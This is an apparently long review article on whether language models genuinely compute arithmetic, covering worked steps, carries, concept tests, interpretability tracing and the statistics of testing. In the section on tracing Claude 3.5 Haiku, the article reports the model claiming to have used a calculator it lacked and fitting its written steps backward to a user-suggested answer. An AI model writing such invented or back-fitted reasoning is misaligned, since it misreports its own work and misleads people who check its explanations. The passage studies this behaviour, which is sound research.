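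Both versions were almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in their training data, and both failed on larger ones. The researchers then spent $90,000 training the two versions far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, but neither improved on the larger problems.

To explain this, they drew each calculation as a graph. The graph for 7 × 49 starts with the digits, goes on to 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6) and 7 × 4 = 28, and ends with 28 + 6 = 34 and the answer, 343. A value in the graph, together with everything that leads to it, is a fragment that can turn up in other problems. The step 7 × 9 = 63 also occurs in 7 × 59 and 7 × 69, so a model could get 7 × 49 right by putting familiar fragments together. The fragments of a calculation appeared in the training data significantly more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong.

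That is only a correlation, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge, and they had no access to GPT-3's internal activity. Part of the gap may also come from how they measured it. They formally define the fragments as parts of the calculation that the model wrote. A fragment with a mistake can't match training data in which every step is correct, so wrong answers would match less often even if the model were applying a rule and making slips.

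In the same study, 82.3% of the right answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, came with at least one error in the steps. The researchers counted any value that didn't appear in their reference calculation as an error, so some of these may have been harmless differences. But if most were real errors, the steps could not have produced the answers.

Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on tasks with many steps. That forecast has not held up, since the strongest models Mohsenvand tested multiplied 20-digit numbers without a mistake. But GPT-3's failure on larger problems is still evidence about what it learned from its worked examples.

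### How much each step asks of the model

Part of the trouble may be how the examples set out the working. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained very small networks on ordinary text and then on worked examples of all four operations. At first, the working for division involved guessing large parts of the answer, and training the networks twenty times longer raised their accuracy on division only from 0% to 8%.

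Kasliwal then switched to the school method of long division. For 3024 ÷ 6, the working now went:

- Take 30. It contains 6 five times, remainder 0.
- Bring down the 2. It contains 6 zero times, remainder 2.
- Bring down the 4 to make 24. It contains 6 four times, remainder 0.

The answer is 504, and no step needs more than a small division. Accuracy on division by a single digit rose from 4.0% to 86.7% with this working and with the training examples arranged from easy to hard. Because both things changed, the new working may not account for the whole increase.

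The network still got multiplication wrong, and its errors show that it failed at the addition. It multiplied single digits correctly and put the right number of zeros after each product, but the format then required it to add as many as nine numbers in a single step, which was the hardest part of the problem. A person would add them two at a time.

Even the better version of the worked steps did not teach the networks a method that works for numbers of every size. When Kasliwal tested the networks on four-digit numbers, which were not in the training data, their accuracy was zero. GPT-3, a much larger model, had failed in the same way.

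### Taking the steps away

Removing worked steps is one way to test whether a model has learned anything from them beyond their appearance. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* with a two-layer network with four attention heads per layer, which learned to multiply two four-digit numbers.

At the start of training, each example included full working. In this format, 12 × 34 would read "48 + 360 (408) = 408", where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30 and the number in brackets is the running total. Training then removed eight more tokens from the start of the working on each pass through the data, until only the question and the answer remained. As the working got shorter, the network had to do the missing steps internally.

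After 13 passes through 80,800 examples with worked steps, a small network got 100% of 1,000 new problems right. An identical network trained on the same problems with only the answers got less than 1% right, as did a larger one with 12 layers and eight heads per layer. But the small answers-only network got about 81% of individual digits right, so scoring digits separately would have made it look fairly competent.

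#### What each digit depends on

Both networks wrote the units digit first, so they didn't have to look ahead for carries. Multiplication is still harder than addition because each column combines several products. Call the digits of the two numbers a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the units. The products that belong in column k add up to

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

Adding the carry from the column before gives the column's full total, which determines both the digit to write and the carry to pass on:

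$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The first carry, r₋₁, is 0. Here is 12 × 34:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Full total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

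In multiplication, carries can exceed 1, and each digit of the answer depends on the digit products in its own column and in every column to its right. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on ten of these products.

The answers-only network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Dziri and colleagues had found something similar in their models. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can learn these shortcuts without doing long multiplication, but there is no such shortcut for the middle digits.

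#### Storing products for later

The successful network learned to collect the products of digit pairs. While it reads the second number and begins the answer, each attention head in the first layer attends mainly to two digits, one from each number. The head's output blends the codes for those two digits, which identifies the pair and therefore their product. The network stores this information at the current token's position, and heads in the second layer retrieve it when it is needed.

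The hundreds digit depends on the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus any carry from the lower columns. Bai and colleagues found information about a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, and about a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂. They found information about two products from the tens column at the position of the answer's first token.

Two tests support this account. The researchers changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to the digits they depend on, while many of those links were missing in the answers-only network. A linear probe could also read the full column totals much more accurately from the successful network. A linear probe can only approximate a product of two digits by itself, unlike a carry in addition, so its success here is better evidence that the network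 did the computation.

The written steps in the training examples multiply the whole first number by one digit of the second, as in 12 × 4 = 48, but the network seems to store products of single digits and combine them by column. So it can't simply have memorized the written steps and carried them out internally.

#### Teaching the running sum

If the answers-only network lacked column totals, teaching it the totals should be enough. Bai and colleagues attached a simple readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the full total for every digit of the answer. For 12 × 34, the targets would be 8, 10 and 4. They added the readouts' errors to the ordinary training objective:

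$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong tokens, z is a readout's prediction for column k, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With this "running sum" objective, the two-layer network reached 99% without any written working. It learned the digits from the outside in.

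The network had no written steps to imitate this time, so success can't depend on imitating them. Both successful methods gave the network information about intermediate values, one as text and the other as numerical targets. The second also required a person to choose which values the network should track, and Bai and colleagues accept that this method is specific to the task.

A transformer may still be able to learn multiplication from answers. The same paper cites a model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. The experiments also covered only four-digit numbers, so they don't show whether the successful network's method would work for five-digit numbers.

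### Numbers in a line and numbers on a grid

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependency. They argue that a digit of the answer depends on tokens that are far apart, and that ordinary training doesn't lead a transformer to connect them. In March 2026, Wei replied in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits.

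Wei uses binary numbers and lays out their digit products on a grid. The number 3 is 11 in binary, so 3 × 3 starts as a block of four 1s. At every step, each value outside the left column moves one cell down and one to the left. In the left column, a 2 becomes 0 and passes a 1 to the cell below.

| Place value | Right column at start | Left column at start | Left after step 1 | Left after step 2 | Left after step 3 |
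|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The left column ends with a 1 in the eights and a 1 in the units, which makes 9.

A network with only 321 parameters learned this rule, which it applies to every cell and its immediate neighbours until nothing changes. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six binary digits, and it then solved every sampled problem correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 binary digits.

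But the grid already contains every digit product, so the network only has to move, add and carry. A language model receives its numbers in a line, so it does have to deal with the distances, as Wei accepts. The reply shows that multiplication needn't be hard for a neural network, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of why a transformer that reads digits in sequence fails to learn it.

Wei's experiment is also an extreme case of learning from worked steps. Each training example was a grid partway through a calculation, and the target was the correct grid one step later. Three transformers and two other networks learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same examples, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply the step repeatedly to larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to their attention, which depends on the number of cells, so a pattern learned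 on small grids turns into noise on large ones. The small network succeeded because it could not make its rule depend on the size of the grid.

### Giving one model another's working

A model may have learned to write good worked steps without relying on them for the answer. Dalton tested this in November 2026 on three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved at successive stages of its later training. The first had learned from example answers, the second had also learned from preferences between answers, and the third had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

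Each version added numbers of two, four and six digits, once showing its working and once giving only the answer. The table includes only the sums for which the version finished both responses.

| Version | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| Example-trained | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preference-trained | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's gain, 6.2 percentage points, was statistically significant. Its working corrected 32 wrong answers but made 14 right ones wrong. The gain was not significantly larger than the example-trained version's, so the experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning made working more useful to the model that wrote it.

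Dalton then swapped the working between versions. All three versions did about equally well when given the same working, and all did best with the final version's working. The later training seems to have improved the working the model writes more than how well it uses working it is given.

On a separate set of 100 mostly two-digit sums, the example-trained and final versions hardly needed working at all:

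| Version that answers | No working | Working by the example-trained version | Working by the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-trained | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Some of the loss came from wrong working. In ten cases, both versions could get the sum right unaided, but the example-trained version's working led to a wrong answer. When given that working, the example-trained version gave the same wrong answer all ten times, while the final version gave it seven times and the right answer three times.

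So the working affects the answer, but this doesn't show that the models calculate from it. Finished working may already contain the total, which a model could copy. Dalton leaves open whether the models calculate from the working, check it or extract an answer from it.

When Dalton interrupted these 100 sums two thirds of the way through the working and asked for the answer, accuracy was only 17 to 22%, although both versions had been almost perfect with no working. Unfinished working apparently leads a model away from an answer it could have given at the start. In longer sums, too, the right answer usually became stable only near the end of the working.

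### What the carry statements do

Worked steps contain headings and repetition as well as arithmetic, and only some of this should matter. Dalton blocked the model's attention to each statement in turn and measured how much its later predictions changed. Statements that added in a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", had more influence in the preference-trained and final versions than in the example-trained one. Formatting and restatements of the problem had little influence in any version.

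When the model had to continue the calculation by itself, hiding the statement that used a carry lowered accuracy little more than hiding a random statement did. The model still had access to the earlier line where the carry arose, so Dalton hid both lines. The final version's accuracy then fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when two random statements were hidden. The example-trained version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1%, compared with 89.3% when two random statements were hidden.

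This is fairly good evidence that the model relies partly on the written carries. It isn't conclusive, because hiding the two lines also changed digits in other columns and sometimes stopped the model from finishing.

Dalton also tried to change a carry inside the network, partway through the working. The test used pairs of four-digit sums with different carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change only that column's digit. One method learned which part of the network's activity to swap between the two sums. On 64 new pairs, this method produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the example-trained version and 12.5% in the final version. Activation patching, applied to the eight tokens before the column's calculation, never produced the predicted answer.

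The model may still use carries despite these failures. Once a carry is written down, the network may not need a separate internal record of it, and the interventions left the written carry in place. The probe results fit this explanation. Two thirds of the way through the working, probes identified the incoming carry 57% of the time in the example-trained version and 61% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time.

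### A square root and two cosines

Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on three problems for which the model wrote out steps. One required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote the correct steps, and the written step matched the calculation inside the model. The researchers found features for the square root of 64 that led to the answer, and Claude still worked out 8 as the root of 64 when they suggested different final answers in the prompt.

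Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't easily compute without a calculator. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, but their method misses part of what the network does, so Claude may have done something to make its guess more plausible.

In the last case, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Tracing showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for that division, Claude became less likely to write 0.8, and when they changed the suggested answer, the cosine Claude wrote changed to match.

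A teacher marking the last solution would find that 5 × 0.8 is 4, and could catch the problem only by checking the cosine independently. Claude did some real arithmetic, but it worked backward from the answer to the step, although the written solution presents the step as leading to the answer.

These three examples show that one model can write equally convincing steps whether it has calculated them, invented them or fitted them to an answer. They are too few to show how often the model calculates the steps it writes.

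### Steps that mean nothing

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes maze experiments with transformers whose training examples included the steps of a search algorithm. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such steps as a record of thought, identifies the algorithm as A*, which explores the most promising routes first. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check whether the model's written steps are valid and lead to its solution.

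Valid steps were not a reliable sign of a correct solution. Models trained on examples whose working was unrelated to the problem still performed well. Reinforcement learning improved the solutions whether or not the steps were valid, and the length of the working did not depend on how much computation a problem required.

*Position* suggests that worked steps may help because they give the training data a consistent pattern, whatever the steps mean. Each extra token also gives a transformer another forward pass, which it could use for calculations unrelated to the written steps. So better answers after training on worked steps don't prove that the model follows those steps.

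It is less clear that arithmetic works like this. In the running-sum experiment, a network learned multiplication with the help of correct column totals and no extra tokens, so the content of the intermediate values probably mattered. Bai and colleagues did not check this directly, either by repeating the gradual-removal experiment with working taken from other problems or by using wrong totals as targets.

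### When copying steps becomes calculating

Copying a procedure can also be calculating. A child who copies the school method exactly, one column after another, is adding. A network is also calculating if it can do each step in one forward pass, finds what the step needs in the text or on the grid, and uses the result in later steps. Wei's small network meets these conditions at every length tested. Kasliwal's long division came fairly close to meeting them for numbers of familiar size, but the multiplication format failed the first condition because it required adding nine numbers at once.

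Written steps are less likely to reflect the model's actual computation when the model can't do a step or doesn't need it. If a model has written "the cosine is" but can't calculate the cosine, it may fill in a plausible number. It can solve an easy sum such as 36 + 59 without written steps, so its account of the method can be wrong even when the answer is right.

Written steps should therefore matter most on problems that are too long to do in one forward pass but easy to divide up. The running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues fit this prediction, because written working greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. Working that was only for show would be unlikely to make such a difference.

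In a sharper test, a researcher would change one carry in the model's own working and let the model continue. Suppose a model is adding 457 + 568 and has written "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1". If the researcher changes this to "carry 0", a model that calculates from its working should get 1015, while one that gets its answer some other way should still get 1025.

But a model that uses its working could also answer 1025, if it corrects the carry of 0 because 15 units contain a ten. The answer alone wouldn't show whether the model had used the working. The researcher would have to check whether it corrected the carry and could explain the correction, though the explanation might also be copied. Children can learn the principles behind a procedure by practising it on related sums, one after another. None of these experiments tested whether a network can do the same by training on worked steps.

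## Whether models pass tests of conceptual knowledge

Someone who knows the principles of addition can apply them to sums that look unfamiliar. Tests of children's conceptual knowledge rely on this, and several groups have given language models the same kind of test.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of tests on plain addition. They used 100,000 pairs of numbers of up to 20 digits, asked for step-by-step answers, and tested models from Meta, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, among others. They argue that a model that has grasped addition should never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, should give the same answer when the two numbers are swapped, and should do equally well when other symbols replace the digits.

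Many models failed the length test. Their accuracy dropped at 4 to 6 digits and recovered at 8 to 10. Yan and colleagues think this is because the models learned separate patterns for different lengths. The way numbers are split into tokens could also make accuracy uneven across lengths, since Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

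### Swapping the two numbers

Addition is commutative, meaning a + b always equals b + a. Yan and colleagues gave models pairs of numbers to add in both orders. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose its most likely next token, it got one order right and the other wrong in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15%.

Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy almost predicts this failure rate, so the failures need not mean that the model is ignorant of the principle. It got 83% of sums right. If its mistakes in the two orders were unrelated, it would get the first right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14%, of pairs. A person who made slips at the same rate would violate the principle about as often.

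The researchers got stronger evidence by also running each sum ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. In 1,771 pairs (3.5%), Llama3.3-70B failed all ten tries in one order but could add the same numbers in the other. Random slips would rarely produce this pattern, so the order must affect how this model calculates. The larger Qwen2.5-72B did this for only 25 pairs.

A child shows knowledge of commutativity by saying that 38 + 57 must equal 57 + 38 without working out either sum. Yan and colleagues didn't show the models both sums together and ask whether they must be equal. They tested whether the models' procedure was consistent, and a model could fail that test while knowing the principle.

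### Adding with letters

For the symbol test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 with letters, in one version u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c. They didn't tell the models which letter stood for which digit. Instead they supplied the sums of all pairs of letters, the column method and two worked examples. In these letters, 457 + 568 is hvy + ver:

- y + r = dv. Write v, carry d.
- v + e = dd, and the carried d makes da. Write a, carry d.
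- h + v = c, and the carried d makes du. Write u, carry d.

The answer is duav, or 1025.

| Model | Right with digits | Right with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2% | 56.0% |

The paper's abstract gives accuracy with letters as 7.5% or less, but that figure is Claude's score. The last two models in the table, which write a long chain of thought before answering, did much better. No model in the study is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results may be weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

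Yan and colleagues conclude that models match patterns and have not learned the rule.

This is an odd test of a missing concept, because someone with no idea what addition is could get every answer from the table of letters. A model that fails has failed to carry out a procedure it was given, and Panda and colleagues found that models also fail in this way with ordinary numbers when the procedure is long. However, a solver who understood addition might notice that the letters stand for digits, translate them, add, and translate back. Most of these models either didn't identify this correspondence or couldn't use it reliably.

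Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on one kind of sum didn't enable it to do the other. After training on ordinary sums, it got 97% of those right but none of the letter sums. After training on letter sums, it got 31% of those right but none of the ordinary ones, perhaps because it had learned to answer in letters.

Yan and colleagues also tried stating the column method, with worked examples, before ordinary sums. The drop of 29 percentage points they highlight is for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a score for handling carries that another language model assigned. With three versions of the instructions, its score fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%. Llama3.2-11B went from 17% to 9%, 20% and 14%, so stating the rule didn't help much but didn't always hurt.

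### Missing concept or interference

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, also replaced the digits, but they gave each model a dictionary from digits to symbols, used sums of three to five digits, and accepted answers in ordinary digits. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o got 94% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 100%, compared with 10% and 16% in the study by Yan and colleagues. The principles of addition are the same in both tests, so the low scores in Yan and colleagues' study must be due in large part to the missing dictionary, the longer sums or the need to answer in letters.

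De Leeuw and colleagues then chose symbols with distracting meanings. In one prompt, "34825 + 6071 =" became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", where "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. The right answer is 40896.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
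| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o always attempted the sum but got most of the last group wrong. DeepSeek-R1 answered the question itself in 10% of those runs, and o1 did so in 6%. Each percentage comes from only five sums, repeated ten times each. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which is a strange coincidence for two unrelated models.

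De Leeuw and colleagues interpret the errors as evidence that models don't genuinely reason. But the same models could translate and add when the symbols meant nothing, so the errors look more like interference from the words. People have similar trouble naming the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better.

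Digits interfere even more than words when used as substitute symbols. In a further test of Qwen2.5-7B, Yan and colleagues let each digit stand for a different digit. Accuracy on sums of up to three digits was 1.3%, compared with 55% when letters stood for digits. Elsewhere the paper reports 29% for letters, which is still far higher than 1.3%. Both versions require the same understanding of addition, but the model did much worse with the familiar symbols.

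Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (January 2026) reported a similar problem with real numerals in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. They wrote 336 calculations in 20 other scripts. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, for example, 457 is ४५७. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B all translated every Devanagari number correctly. Yet accuracy on the calculations fell by about 66 to 87% across the scripts. Naming the script didn't help, but translating the word for the operation into a matching language did. Listing which numeral meant which digit helped most. Models also made more errors with scripts that needed more tokens per digit.

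None of that help teaches anything about addition, so a list of numerals shouldn't have made much difference if the models had lacked the concept. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama models share neurons across symbols, words and code, which also suggests that the skill isn't confined to one notation, although all three notations are familiar.

People experience this kind of interference when they calculate in other number bases. In base 9, the columns are worth 1, 9, 81 and so on, and *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example 27 + 62 = 100. The units add up to nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and the same happens in the nines column once the carry is added. Someone used to base 10 may well write 89 out of habit, even if they fully understand carrying.

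Newer models seem to overcome the habit, at least with short numbers. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a test with non-decimal bases. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (May 2026) includes a sample answer to 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146. This uses place value, since 66 in base 7 means six sevens and six units. But converting bases is a standard textbook exercise, so the model may have learned it as one more procedure.

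### Learning a principle without the arithmetic

A small network can learn commutativity even where no calculation would help. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on invented operations.

One operation, written ⊕, combines six symbols and gives an arbitrary result that depends on the symbols but not their order. If a training example gives r₄ as the result for the symbols numbered 6, 3, 5, 3, 5 and 2, the test might present them in the order 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6. The researchers picked r₄ at random, so the network can't work it out from the numbers and has to treat the new order as equivalent to the one it saw. It also has to learn that z₀ acts like zero, so inserting it anywhere doesn't change the result.

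The network got over 99% of unseen cases right for both commutativity and the zero property. It needed between 10,000 and 20,000 training examples per operation to learn commutativity, and about 1,000 to learn the zero property. With 13 symbols there are almost three million possible sequences, so the network had seen less than 1% of them. With seven symbols there are only 46,656, and it may have needed to see up to 43% of them.

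Chang and colleagues also trained the network on three operations for which order matters, including one that returns the last symbol. The network learned these too, so it wasn't ignoring order everywhere. These operations serve the same purpose as 5 − 3 = 3 − 5 in the test for children.

The network did no better on real addition with remainders than on ⊕, which suggests that it had learned commutativity without learning to add. But it learned each operation from thousands of examples, and the researchers didn't test whether it could recognize a new commutative operation from a few. A child who sees why 5 + 8 equals 8 + 5 can also apply the idea to numbers of any size, which the experiment didn't require the network to do.

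### Problems that make no sense

Children sometimes calculate an answer when they should say the problem can't be solved. In a French study from 1980, 78% of first- and second-graders gave a captain's age when told only that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on the ship. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) looked at whether models do the same.

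A review of 213 studies of models and word problems found that the most popular collections consist mainly of standard problems, which a solver can do by choosing the right operations for the given numbers. One such collection, GSM8K, appeared in 146 of the studies. Other problems also require thinking about the situation. For example, four 2.5-metre planks contain ten metres of wood but yield only eight one-metre planks, because the leftover half-metres can't be joined.

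Strohmaier and colleagues gave each of five OpenAI models 287 problems five times. The model o3 solved all 213 standard problems every time. On 39 classic non-standard problems, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% for GPT-5.

The models declined to answer about a third of the senseless problems. These were mostly problems like the captain's age, which is famous enough that the models may have recognized it. They were worse at spotting less obvious nonsense. Given a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, which is over 22 years, o3 calculated savings of $324,775 without comment. Overall, o3 treated 29% of the senseless problems as ordinary ones.

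Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models, like many students, have become very good at solving word problems without making sense of them. They argue partly that a model given "three plus two is" doesn't calculate and only continues with the likeliest word. Evidence from inside networks contradicts this, since a model can compute a sum in order to predict the next word. Their test results support the conclusion better, but show a partial failure. They themselves think that the models probably still beat students on these problems, and that different prompts or training could help. The only instruction they gave the model was that it was solving a mathematical word problem, which may have encouraged it to produce a number.

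Models do worse on a stricter test, partly because of how it is scored. *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted a problem as mastered only if a model passed nine checks on it. These included removing a necessary fact, scrambling the words and redefining a rule, for instance by making a triangle's area four times the sum of its sides. GPT-4 got 95% of GSM8K problems right but mastered only 67%. A model that passed each check 95.4% of the time, independently, would pass all nine only 65% of the time, so nine chances to fail would produce about the same drop even if no check were harder than the original problem. Scrambling the words is also a doubtful check, because a reader who can unscramble and solve the problem would fail it.

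*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (September 2026) separates calculating from objecting more clearly. It describes a model that could pick the right answer when it was offered but often failed to say when it was missing. On problems such as how many loads of 14 are needed for 96 items (seven), the model scored 18 out of 20 when the right answer was offered and 2 out of 20 when it wasn't. On time calculations, giving the model the result or asking it a yes-or-no question largely fixed the problem. The model could evidently reject a wrong answer, but it often didn't use its own arithmetic to do so.

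### Hard questions right, easy ones wrong

If a learner can multiply fractions, a teacher will assume they can multiply whole numbers. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested in September 2026 whether models' successes follow this kind of order. They used 4,118 school questions and the records of 18,066 students, and worked out which questions depend on which from New York State's mathematics standards. For each question a learner got right, they calculated

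$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{prerequisite questions answered correctly}}{\text{all prerequisite questions}}$$

Qwen3-80B, the best of eight models, got 92.5% of questions right, while students got 79.6%. But it got all the prerequisites right for only 48% of the questions it answered correctly, compared with 73% for students. On average, though, it got about the same share of prerequisites right as the students did.

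Another language model had labelled the concepts in each question, and a check of 400 questions found 79% of the labels correct. For those questions alone, the figures were 56% for Qwen3-80B and 82% for students. These questions had an average of 7.7 prerequisites. If Qwen3-80B's mistakes were random, it would get that many right about 55% of the time. This is close to the actual 56%, so there is little sign that its successes follow the expected order.

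The students' figure is harder to interpret, because students in homework records usually attempt only some of the questions. If a student had attempted just one of a question's prerequisites, the figure would be about 80% by chance alone. A fair comparison would use students and models that had attempted the same number of prerequisites.

Cui and colleagues also showed models three solved examples before each question. When the examples covered prerequisites, the accuracy of three Qwen models changed by less than one percentage point. Examples similar to the question helped more, which suggests that the models benefited from solutions they could follow closely. These results don't show that the models lacked the prerequisites, since a student who already knew them wouldn't gain much from a reminder either.

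### What a correct explanation is worth

The link between explaining and calculating seems weaker in models than in children. When Yan and colleagues had six small models explain addition before doing a sum, scores for handling carries rose in three and fell in the other three. Qwen1.5-7B's score fell from 47% to 8%. The researchers didn't grade the explanations, so the weaker models may also have explained addition badly.

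A model could in principle report something about its calculation, because later forward passes can draw on activity stored at earlier tokens. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that asking a model how it solved a problem only makes it generate more text, and so can't reveal the process. But a model may instead repeat the usual explanation, as Claude did in its account of 36 + 59.

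A textbook explanation of carrying is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a child, because the model has read far more such explanations. Explaining an unfamiliar mistake would be stronger evidence. Suppose a tester invents a method that puts each carried 1 two columns to the left instead of one. For 457 + 568, it gives 11,015 instead of 1,025. Someone who understands place value can explain that each carry is now worth ten times what it should be, so the carry from the units adds 90 too much, the one from the tens 900 and the one from the hundreds 9,000, which makes the total error 9,990. A model that gave this explanation, and used it to predict the errors in new sums before working them out, would deserve much the same credit as a child who did so.

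## What the evidence says about trusting models on unfamiliar problems

A model that could explain why a misplaced carry makes 457 + 568 come out 9,990 too high might still get the next 20-digit sum wrong, and a model that never gets such sums wrong might be unable to explain anything. Correct explanations and correct sums are therefore evidence about different kinds of unfamiliar problems, so whether to trust a model on a new problem depends on what is unfamiliar about it.

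| Evidence | What it supports | Common wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| A traced circuit | The model uses this mechanism on problems of the kind and size traced | It uses the same mechanism on larger numbers |
| A test on longer numbers | The model can add numbers of that length, in that layout, with digits chosen the same way | It has a rule that covers every sum |
| A test of concepts | The model can adapt to new forms of a problem | It will also calculate accurately |
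| A correct written solution | The answer follows from the steps, as far as someone has checked them | The model found the answer by those steps |
| A proof or program that a computer has checked or run | This answer is right, if the formal statement or program matches the question | The next answer will be right without a check |

The circular representations of numbers that researchers traced in Llama 3.1 8B are a good reason to expect the model to use the same method on a two-digit sum they never tried, but they don't show how it would handle 20-digit sums. Within the range of problems it covers, a traced circuit can justify more trust than a list of right answers. For example, anyone who accepts the carry rule that Quirke and colleagues found in their small networks has a reason to trust those networks on long carry chains, even if no test included one.

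A calculation can get harder without getting longer. Panda and colleagues also varied how far back each step's inputs could come from. When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, rather than only the latest result, average accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on procedures of the same lengths. A model's score on long procedures of one kind is therefore a poor guide to its score on equally long procedures of another kind.

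### A test that misleads

Suppose a model gets 300 random 20-digit sums right. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have had only a 5% chance of doing so:

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A tester can therefore be fairly confident that the model gets fewer than 1% of such sums wrong. But the model may still be unable to follow a carry through five columns. The digits in a column add up to 9 one time in ten, and a 20-digit sum has 16 places where a run of five such columns could start. In 1,000 random sums, the expected number of these runs is

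$$1{,}000 \times 16 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^5 = 0.16$$

The table also gives the expected numbers for shorter runs. The last column shows roughly how often the model could fail at each kind of run and still have a 5% chance of passing the test of 300.

| Neighbouring columns that all add up to 9 | Expected in 300 sums | Expected in 1,000 sums | Failure rate still possible after 300 right answers |
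|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 57 | 190 | 5% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 18 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 100% |

A model that failed at every five-column run would pass the test about 95% of the time. The tester would need about 19,000 random sums to have a 95% chance of including at least one such run.

Bie and colleagues chose digits at random, so the 10,000 sums they gave each model, with up to 100 digits per number, would contain only about five chains of five columns. Their accuracy figures therefore provide almost no information about long chains, though this doesn't affect their main results, which concern much more common mistakes. Their marking was also lenient. If the right answer was 1234, they would accept a response that mentioned 1234 but gave 9999 as the final answer.

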